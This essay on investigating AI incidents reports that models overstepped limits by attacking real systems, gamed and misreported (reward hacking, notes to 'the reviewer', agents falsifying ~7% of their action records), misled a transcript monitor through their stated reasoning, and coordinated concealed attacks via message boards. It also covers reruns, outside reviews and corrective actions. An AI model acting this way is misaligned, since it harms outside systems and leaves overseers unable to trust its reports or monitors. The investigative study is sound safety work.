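Hospitals commonly investigate serious incidents through root cause analysis, a structured method for tracing an incident to its underlying causes. In *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (2017), Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues argued that the name encourages people to look for a single cause. They also found that hospitals often investigate each incident separately and so miss patterns across organisations. Investigations vary in quality, they found, and internal politics can shape the findings.

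A simpler method, the *five whys*, comes from Toyota. Taiichi Ohno, who developed the company's production system, illustrated it with a machine that had stopped because an overload had blown a fuse. The overload happened because a bearing lacked oil, the bearing lacked oil because the pump was weak, and the pump was weak because its shaft was worn. The shaft had worn because there was no filter to keep out metal scraps. Without a filter, the machine would have stopped again even after the fuse was replaced.

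This works well when one thing leads to another in a line. Alan Card, in *The Problem with "5 Whys"* (2017), objected to its use in healthcare because it sends investigators down one path and ignores the others. The Mythos 5 incident shows the difficulty. Someone could ask why the model harmed real systems and reason like this:

The test network was misconfigured, which allowed access to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and nobody checked the connection before the test.

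Someone else could start from the same question and reason like this:

The model saw signs that the systems were real, but explained them away and carried on. Its training had not taught it well enough to stop, and Anthropic had left out some of the tasks that teach stopping, because the evidence for them was weak.

Anthropic's findings support both chains. A security team would probably produce the first and an alignment team the second, and each could believe it had found the root cause. Allspaw suggested in *The Infinite Hows* (2014) that reviewers ask "how" more often than "why", because people describe what they did when asked "how did you decide the network was sealed?" but defend themselves when asked "why didn't you check?"

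Sometimes no single change looks like a fault, even on close inspection. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have together caused the problem.

#### Testing each factor

Reviewers should list everything that might have contributed to the incident, then ask of each item whether the outcome would have been different without it. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the networks had been sealed as intended, so the open connection easily meets this test. Other factors may meet it too, so reviewers rarely end up with only one cause.

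Checking whether an incident would still have happened without a given factor identifies too many causes. For example, there would have been no incident if Anthropic had never tested its models, so reviewers have to ask whether a condition was unusual or could reasonably have been changed. This check also misses causes when either would have been enough on its own. If a test network had two open routes to the internet, closing only one would not have stopped the agent, so neither route would count as a cause. Reviewers can catch this by considering what would have happened with factors removed in pairs.

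#### Mapping the whole system

James Reason's model of accidents treats an organisation's safeguards as layers, each with gaps, like slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the gaps line up. Some gaps are mistakes made on the day, and others are weaknesses that have existed for years. For an AI evaluation, the layers might be the sealed network, the instructions, live monitoring, and the model's own tendency to stop. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its interim account of August 31, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on the configuration of the test environment.

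The picture is easy to understand, but it can suggest that the layers fail independently and that adding another layer always helps. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts can interact badly. Her method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), starts with a diagram of who controls what. Here it would run from Anthropic's managers through the evaluation team, Irregular and the test network to the model. Investigators ask what each person or group was responsible for, what information they received, and why their decisions made sense to them. They then look across the whole diagram for missing instructions and feedback.

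An investigator using CAST would notice that no information about internet traffic seems to have reached anyone who could have stopped a test. But the method takes time and training, and a team that reviews a minor near miss every week won't use it each time. A simple list of contributing factors is enough for most events, and the full CAST diagram is worth the effort after serious harm or when several organisations were involved.

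### When an AI model took the actions

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear task or a faulty tool. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The last term describes behaviour and does not imply that an AI thinks like a person.

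All three groups of factors appear in Anthropic's case. The training of Mythos 5 was a system factor. The open connection, the false statement about it, and the lack of any limit on where the models could search were contextual factors. Mythos 5 then misread the evidence, which was a cognitive error. The groups can overlap, but sorting factors this way makes a review less likely to cover only the part that one team understands.

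#### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it after an incident. Ezell and colleagues point out that this written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so investigators cannot assume it shows why the model acted as it did.

Anthropic found several signs of this in Mythos 5. When researchers interrupted the run and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers. The figure rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When the model acknowledged possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission, and it stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

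The model's stated reasons also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. An investigator should probably also form a view of the model's actions before reading its explanation.

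Anthropic also used tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity. The results hinted that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but the company considers them inconclusive.

#### Rerunning the incident

Investigators can use experiments to study what would have changed the outcome of an incident involving an AI model. They cut the transcript just before an important action, change one detail, let the model continue many times, and count how often it does the same thing. Investigators of a plane crash can't put the pilot back in the same situation and repeat it this way.

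| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added stronger signs that the systems were real | The model mentioned that they might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted against them about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
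| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was a real, established business | It engaged with the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23%, nearly all of it reading without changing anything |
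| Research model | Offered a way to end a broken task without penalty | It gave up every time within four turns of losing its target |

The results suggest that similar-looking incidents had different causes. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, and its behavior depended on whether it had permission. Mythos 5 continued despite strong hints and stopped reliably only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model probably looked for other targets partly because it had no way to quit. Giving all three models more realistic warnings would have done little to change Opus 4.7's behavior.

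Reruns begin partway through a run in which the model has already been misbehaving, which may make further misbehaviour more likely. Another AI model often simulated the replies from outside systems, and AI graders classified most of the results. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage. The method also requires the exact model and a complete transcript, so a company that has deleted either can't use it.

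### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. The main evidence was that the models kept saying so. But the company's account included facts that didn't fit this explanation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real. Before July, Anthropic had also written in its published assessment of Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task.

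On August 31, Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two problems in the models. One was motivated reasoning, which it later called *biased reasoning*, where the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still listed open questions, including how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet.

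For the September report, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the signs, but something about being in the middle of the task kept it from doing so.

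Another incident weakened the purely operational explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, which an accidental connection cannot explain. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They found similar results in models from other companies.

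Anthropic looked for a root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in the model's training and did not find one. A version trained with more of the tasks that reward stopping showed less bias, averaging about 2.8 on a ten-point scale where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model. The decision to leave such tasks out is therefore a likely contributing factor, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models.

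The July account was more incomplete than wrong. The open connection remained a cause, and later evidence revealed others. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It had been in a hurry to disclose, which was a good reason to publish early but did not justify presenting its conclusions as final.

In its July account, Anthropic also drew a hopeful conclusion from a single run. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic took this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that more testing was needed. When researchers reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An early account is safer if it states what happened, labels explanations as provisional, and says what evidence would change them. UK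 AISI published an initial report on the facts first, then *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) more than two months later.

### Writing it up

Google's book says that "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed." Senior engineers at Google check whether the team collected the important data, assessed the full impact, went deep enough into the causes, and planned suitable fixes. Even small facts need checking. The day after publishing its September report, Anthropic corrected it to say that the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

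Google's sample post-mortem also has a heading for where the team got lucky, which is worth copying. The template below fits on a page, and its right-hand column applies it to the Mythos 5 incident.

| Heading | Entry for the Mythos 5 incident |
|---|---|
| Summary | During a hacking exercise, the model reached the real internet and published a malicious package. |
| Harm | Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model entered one security company's database. |
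| Evidence | Full transcript and the model itself. Unclear: whether anyone kept and reviewed network logs. |
| Timeline | Action 30: reaches the internet. About 70: commits to the plan. About 1,400: publishes the package. July 24: staff find the incident. |
| What people knew | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. To be established: who each thought was checking it. |
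| Contributing factors | Open connection; no check beforehand; false statement about internet access; no stated limits on targets; no live monitoring; biased reasoning and recklessness; training tasks left out. |
| Tests of those factors | A sealed network would have prevented the incident. In reruns, a reminder of the scope usually stopped the model if it came immediately before the action. Stronger hints that the systems were real did not. |
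| Where we got lucky | The repository removed the package within an hour. The systems that installed it probably all belonged to security firms that were checking new packages. |
| Still unknown | Why this model reasoned so much worse than others. |
| Corrective actions | Verify before every test that the network is sealed. Add an owner and a date for this and every other action. |
| Review and version | Names of reviewers from outside the team; date; what has changed since the last version, and why. |

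## Who should investigate

A reviewer from another team can catch errors in a post-mortem but still works for the same company. After a serious incident, the company has to decide whether to bring in outsiders and how much control to give them.

### What a company can learn on its own

An internal team can start within the hour. It has the logs, the model and the people who ran the test, and it knows what normal network activity looks like. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found evidence that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and they blocked the test from running. The company agreed terms with outside investigators nine days later.

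Self-investigation works less well when an honest answer could cost the company money or embrass its leaders. An engineer may freely explain how she found a bad network setting but hesitate to write that a vice-president's deadline led her team to skip a check. The bias can also be unintentional, since people who designed a test tend to think the design reasonable. Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents mainly faulted how it ran its tests, which was the more comfortable explanation for a company that sells the models. That doesn't prove bias, but nobody outside the company could check the explanation before the company revised it.

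Preparing material for outsiders can uncover incidents even before the outsiders read it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), assembling transcripts to share with METR led staff to test runs that the company's first search had missed, and so to the fourth incident.

### How aviation separates the investigator

Under Annex 13, the international rules on aviation accident investigation, an investigation's only objective is to prevent accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Courts and employers can still pursue blame, but in separate proceedings. Countries must also keep their investigators independent of aviation regulators.

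In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1975 because it might have to criticise the department. Its report on Flight 514 criticised the department that same year.

The board can demand records and testimony, but it can't write rules or impose fines. It makes recommendations, and the transportation secretary has 90 days to answer those addressed to the department. Its independence is limited. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and in May 2025 President Trump removed one of them before his term ended.

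The NTSB has only about 400 staff, too few to include an expert on every engine and autopilot, so it brings other organisations into an investigation as *parties*. The FAA is a party by law, and the others are usually the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The parties supply engineers, who gather facts in groups led by the board's investigators. They may propose conclusions, but the board's staff do the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers, and they can't release information without permission. In 2024, the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after an executive talked to reporters about a door panel that had come off in flight.

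Companies that expect lawsuits have a reason to steer an investigation they are helping with. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a report by the policy institute RAND, warned of this conflict and recommended that the US National Transportation Safety Board draw more on independent experts.

Federal law bars lawyers from using any part of the board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But the board treats its investigators' factual reports as separate documents, which courts may admit. An injured passenger can therefore use the facts investigators collected, but has to prove the cause without citing the board's opinion.

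### What England's health investigator keeps confidential

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) applies similar ideas to healthcare in England. It began work in 2017 under another name and became an independent statutory body in October 2023. It looks for risks that affect many hospitals and is not allowed to assign blame or liability in its reports. Hospitals still investigate their own incidents.

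HSSIB can compel people to give it information, and deliberately misleading it is a crime. In return, the law prohibits it from disclosing most of what it collects, including what staff say in interviews. But it may pass information on to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety. Others can apply to the High Court for access, and the judge must weigh the interests of justice against the risk that people will be less willing to talk to investigators.

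Some patients' groups objected that families would be denied access to evidence about their own relatives. The restriction doesn't cover the hospital's original records, and the hospital still has to tell patients what happened, but a family may never learn what a nurse told the investigators.

The NTSB is much more open and usually publishes a large file of evidence with its reports. An AI investigator could borrow from both by publishing most of the machine records and keeping staff interviews confidential.

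HSSIB's independence is also under discussion. In 2025, a government-commissioned review proposed moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Congress ended a similar arrangement for the NTSB.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research examined the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation. The terms they agreed on July 29 gave the three investigators two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

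The agreement listed seven questions. The first six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had investigated and responded.

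They read complete transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so they couldn't run it to repeat its decisions under changed conditions, something Anthropic later did with its own models.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they pointed out that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of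 the relevant activity on the board. If they had left after two days, they would have had a much narrower view of the incident.

Three people couldn't read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes accepted the attackers' point of view. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

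OpenAI had the right to redact anything that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

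#### What the outsiders added

The outside report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). More importantly, the outside report included the kind of evidence that OpenAI mostly left out. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's report contained almost no direct quotations of what the models or the employees were thinking. The outside report showed agents recognising that the attack was beyond their assigned tasks and joining it anyway. It also differed from OpenAI's report on the agents' motive.

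The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but these cases show that anyone investigating an AI agent may not be able to rely on the transcript alone.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covered matters that the outside investigators could not, including why the company's safeguards had failed. But Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. One LessWrong commenter, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the NTSB's level of access and control over their own text, required by law if companies refused.

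### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company can also bring in outsiders before anything goes badly wrong. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models' misalignment (their tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. On October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument.

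Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. That reason will weaken as models improve. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

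Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review know that a problem exists, but they can't examine the examples to judge how serious it is.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing. It then offered better terms, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, pointed out that the company can still require some redactions.

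On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help competitors speed up their own work. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and describe that evidence in general terms.

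METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared the same day. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The table compares the terms. The details of METR's time at Anthropic come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

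| Work by METR | Access | Company's power over the text | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (August) | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers | Could redact anything not public | Limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty |
| Anthropic's misalignment risk (October) | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | No redactions; minor changes of wording |
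| Pace of Anthropic's research (November) | Eleven weeks, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people; about fifteen interviews; internal data | Could redact anything not public | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The investigators in this table with the most access could publish the least of their best evidence, partly because their subject was more commercially sensitive. This means investigators need to negotiate the right to publish separately from access.

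### Should AI have its own NTSB?

METR did all of its work by invitation, whereas a public investigator with legal powers could decide which incidents to examine and what to ask. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. GovAI proposes that the law require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

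A standing body could also compare incidents across companies. Wijk and colleagues mention that other developers' agents have improvised message boards too. An investigator confined to one company can't find out whether these cases have a common cause, and competitors are unlikely to share their training records with one another.

Even voluntary investigations by two organisations can reveal a disagreement that would not appear in a single report. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute published separate reports on the institute's test of Mythos 5 on the same day. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models could tell they were being tested. Neither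 organisation was disinterested, since Anthropic had built the model and the institute had run the test.

A practical objection is that few people can do this work, and AI companies employ many of them at salaries no government agency would match. The NTSB's party system is a partial answer, because company engineers could explain their own systems under an investigator's direction. The agency would still need enough experts of its own to notice when those engineers were wrong or left something out.

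Secrecy is harder to solve. An agency that collected details of every leading laboratory's models and security flaws would attract spies, and companies would fear leaks to competitors. If the agency kept everything secret, the public would have to take its verdicts on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the quality of the investigation. Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, also thinks publication is the main way for rival companies to learn from one another, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult.

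An investigator can also become too close to the industry it examines. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR already has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also wrote that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

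METR's published work gives some evidence against the charge of capture. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, METR said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. But Gyges's point about authority still stands, because even a fair reviewer can't examine what the company declines to show. A government agency would have stronger powers, though it would probably recruit from the same small community and would face political pressure.

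The last objection is that formal investigations are slow. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a report, and an AI company may have replaced the model by then. But repairs don't have to wait for the report. After Flight 514, the FAA began changing its procedures while the board was still investigating, and the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations at any stage. The delay would do more harm if company lawyers told engineers to say nothing, or if an agency insisted on keeping a faulty system unchanged as evidence. An investigator could instead copy the system and its logs within a day or two so that repairs can continue.

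The case for having a small public body investigate is strongest when an incident harms people outside the company or senior managers' decisions are in question. Having it investigate every near miss would be wasteful. Companies can investigate most of those themselves and have an outside reviewer check a sample. A university group could ask a researcher at another university to review its serious mistakes and offer to do the same in return.

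### Terms for an outside review

A company and its reviewers should agree on these terms in writing, preferably before an incident, and publish them with the findings.

- *Scope.* The review covers the company's decisions as well as the model's behaviour. Reviewers can add questions when the evidence calls for them, and they publish a list of anything the company ruled out.
- *Data access.* The company preserves the model and all relevant logs from the first day. Reviewers choose which records to read, test whether the collection is complete, run the model, and interview staff without managers present.
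- *Redaction rules.* The company may remove only agreed kinds of information, such as personal details, trade secrets and security flaws that nobody has fixed yet. It has ten working days to do so. Reviewers mark every removal and state whether a conclusion depends on it, and someone acceptable to both sides settles disputes.
- *Right to publish.* The company can correct factual errors and publish a reply, but it can't veto the report, change its conclusions or delay it beyond a fixed date.
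- *Funding.* Reviewers take no payment from the company and hold no shares in it. They disclose free computing, shared offices and close personal ties. A foundation, a government or a fund to which all the large laboratories contribute could pay for the work, provided that no single laboratory can withdraw the money after a critical report.

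## Turning findings into fixes that last

A post-mortem protects people only through its *corrective actions*, the changes made so that an incident does not recur. Even after a thorough investigation, organisations tend to choose the easiest actions, such as sending an email asking everyone to be more careful.

### Weak and strong fixes

In 2001, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, sorted corrective actions into three levels by strength. Weaker actions depend more on people remembering to do the right thing. The department adapted this *action hierarchy* from a scheme that other industries had used for decades to protect workers. *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, presents the hierarchy with hospital examples. The right-hand column below applies it to a laboratory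 that has tested an AI agent on a network that was still connected to the internet.

| Level | In a hospital | In an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker: reminders, training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Remind nurses to check drip sites every two hours | Email researchers about the incident and require them to confirm the network setting |
| Intermediate: checklists, software changes, less workload, practice in simulations | Have the computer warn of dangerous drug combinations | Add a launch checklist, and a monitor that alerts someone when an agent reaches the internet |
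| Stronger: redesign, simpler or standard processes, controls that make the error impossible | Buy tubing that fits only the correct device | Build a launch tool that won't start a test if it can reach the internet |

Sometimes a laboratory can remove the hazard altogether. If impossible tasks lead agents to look for workarounds, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, the laboratory can delete those tasks.

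Two nurses who each calculate a dose independently are an intermediate safeguard, but a nurse who reviews a colleague's calculation is a weaker one, because the reviewer has already seen an answer and may just agree with it. The same probably applies to an engineer who approves a colleague's settings file at the end of a long day.

Weaker actions are still useful. Staff need training to operate a new launch tool, and a reminder can go out the same day, while the tool takes a month to build. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, accepts weaker actions as temporary measures in its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*, but asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause.

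The levels are predictions based on engineering experience, and a particular fix can work better or worse than its level suggests. For example, computer drug warnings count as intermediate, but if the computer warns about everything, doctors learn to click past the warnings.

### What hospitals choose

Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, reviewed the recommendations from every root cause analysis of the most serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. The 227 analyses came from 36 health services and contained 1,137 recommendations. An expert rated 8% of the recommendations strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 165 of the analyses, investigators made no strong recommendation, and in 31 of those they made only weak ones. They most often proposed revising a policy or document,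 or training staff.

*Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* cites an American study in which investigators also mostly proposed actions unlikely to prevent a repeat. It also cites a survey of Dutch hospital executives, most of whom confirmed that serious incidents recurred in their hospitals and thought weak recommendations might be partly responsible. None of this proves that stronger recommendations would have prevented those incidents. Hibbert and colleagues graded the written recommendations but did not assess what happened to patients afterwards.

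Weak actions probably dominate because an investigating team can carry them out on its own. A ward can rewrite its policy in a week, but replacing its infusion pumps takes money and somebody else's approval. Training also gives the team something to mark as complete before its deadline, which IHI suggests should be 30 to 45 days. Hibbert and colleagues recommended adding more independent investigators to the teams, and more people who understand how equipment and working conditions lead to errors.

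IHI's remedy is for the team to recommend the most effective action it can think of, without worrying about the budget, and for senior leaders to decide whether it is worth the cost. If they refuse, they give their reasons in writing and the team looks for an alternative. This makes it harder for a team to drop an expensive option before any leader has seen it.

AI laboratories have less excuse than hospitals for relying on weak fixes. Much of their equipment is software they wrote themselves, so an engineer may need only a few days to add a control that makes an error impossible.

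### An owner, a date and a test

Each action needs a completion date and one named person responsible for it, who has the authority and money to get it done. IHI advises against making a committee responsible.

Each action also needs a measure of success. A *process measure* shows whether people carried out the change, and an *outcome measure* shows whether it worked. In IHI's example, a hospital introduces new technology to get staff to use hand gel before and after each encounter with a patient. The process measure might be whether staff use the gel in 95 of 100 encounters observed over a week. The outcome measure might be a 20% fall in the infections that staff pass to patients.

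Escapes by AI agents, unlike infections, should be too rare to count, so a laboratory can plant faults instead. Suppose it has built the launch tool that blocks tests on an open network. The process measure is the share of tests that researchers start with the tool, which should be 100%. For the outcome measure, an engineer who didn't build the tool leaves the connection open in 20 practice runs, using a harmless program in place of the agent, and counts how many the tool blocks. Even if it blocks all 20, its failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level, so the engineer should repeat the exercise, especially after anyone changes the tool.

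A fix can also stop working over time. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final review meeting and audits to confirm that staff have kept to the change for 12 to 18 months.

### How the NTSB follows up

The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, so it keeps a public record of who has adopted them. The recipient of a recommendation writes back, the board's staff assess the reply, and the board's members decide whether it is acceptable. Anyone can look up the recommendation, its status and the letters in an online database. The board follows each recommendation until closing it, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

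One successful fix followed the crash of a seaplane near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in September 2022, which killed all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controlled the plane's pitch. The manufacturer's manual had let mechanics judge whether an old ring was good enough to reuse. The manufacturer changed the manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair the mechanism or take it apart. Mechanics no longer have to make that judgement, but they still have to follow the manual. The NTSB, which had recommended the change, closed that recommendation and two related ones in April 2026.

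The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 closed as unacceptable, so about 90% were acceptable. (The board's website lists lower figures for the same year, 67 and 9.) The *2024 Annual Report to Congress* lists 79 and 20 for the previous year, or about 80%, which is close to the historical rate. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) cites an earlier finding that recipients had carried out more than 80% of the nearly 9,000 recommendations the board issued between 1967 and 1995.

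But these percentages leave out open recommendations that recipients are resisting. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with responses the board considered unacceptable, including 60 to the FAA. The board closed only 36 recommendations to the same bodies as acceptable that year. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had either been closed as unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

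A recommendation can be closed while the danger remains. In 2019 the board asked the FAA to bring all commercial air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards. The FAA replied that it had since required more operators to run formal safety management systems. The board did not accept this as a substitute and remained concerned, but the FAA planned nothing further, so in 2025 the board closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. Passengers and Congress can still read both sides' reasons.

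Publicity has limits too. In January 2026 the NTSB issued 50 recommendations after investigating a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington that killed 67 people. Six months later, it credited Congress with important steps but said the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious safety gaps.

The NTSB generally can't set deadlines for other organisations, but a laboratory can set them for itself. After a serious incident, it could publish a similar register that lists each action as open, finished but untested, tested, or refused with reasons. If a security flaw remains, the public entry could omit the technical details but still give the deadline for fixing it.

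### Anthropic's repairs in 2026

Anthropic described a year of repairs in its August 31 account of its alignment and security work. Most concerned *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when a scoring program marks its attempt as successful. Each task and its scorer make up an *environment*. A model can learn to exploit flaws in the scorer, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

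#### The February rollback

In February, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training by returning to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, then changed the training environments and resumed.

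This fix belongs near the top of the hierarchy because it removed the learned habit instead of instructing the model to suppress it. Changing the environments mattered as much as the rollback, since the model could otherwise have learned the habit again. But the fix covers only what staff notice, and the public cannot tell what other habits the model had picked up before the point Anthropic rolled back to.

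#### The April freeze

By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the underlying software and review process. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could cheat, and reinstated them only after they had been repaired and had passed review again.

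A freeze has no level of its own, because it only allows time for other fixes. The new common specification for environments is a stronger action because it standardises the process. The technical barriers against training on a model's reasoning are also stronger actions, to the extent that they block the mistake automatically. Human review is an intermediate action at best.

The 10% figure measures how large the problem was. To judge how well Anthropic solved it, an outsider would need to know how many flawed environments the review missed and what share a similar audit would flag today.

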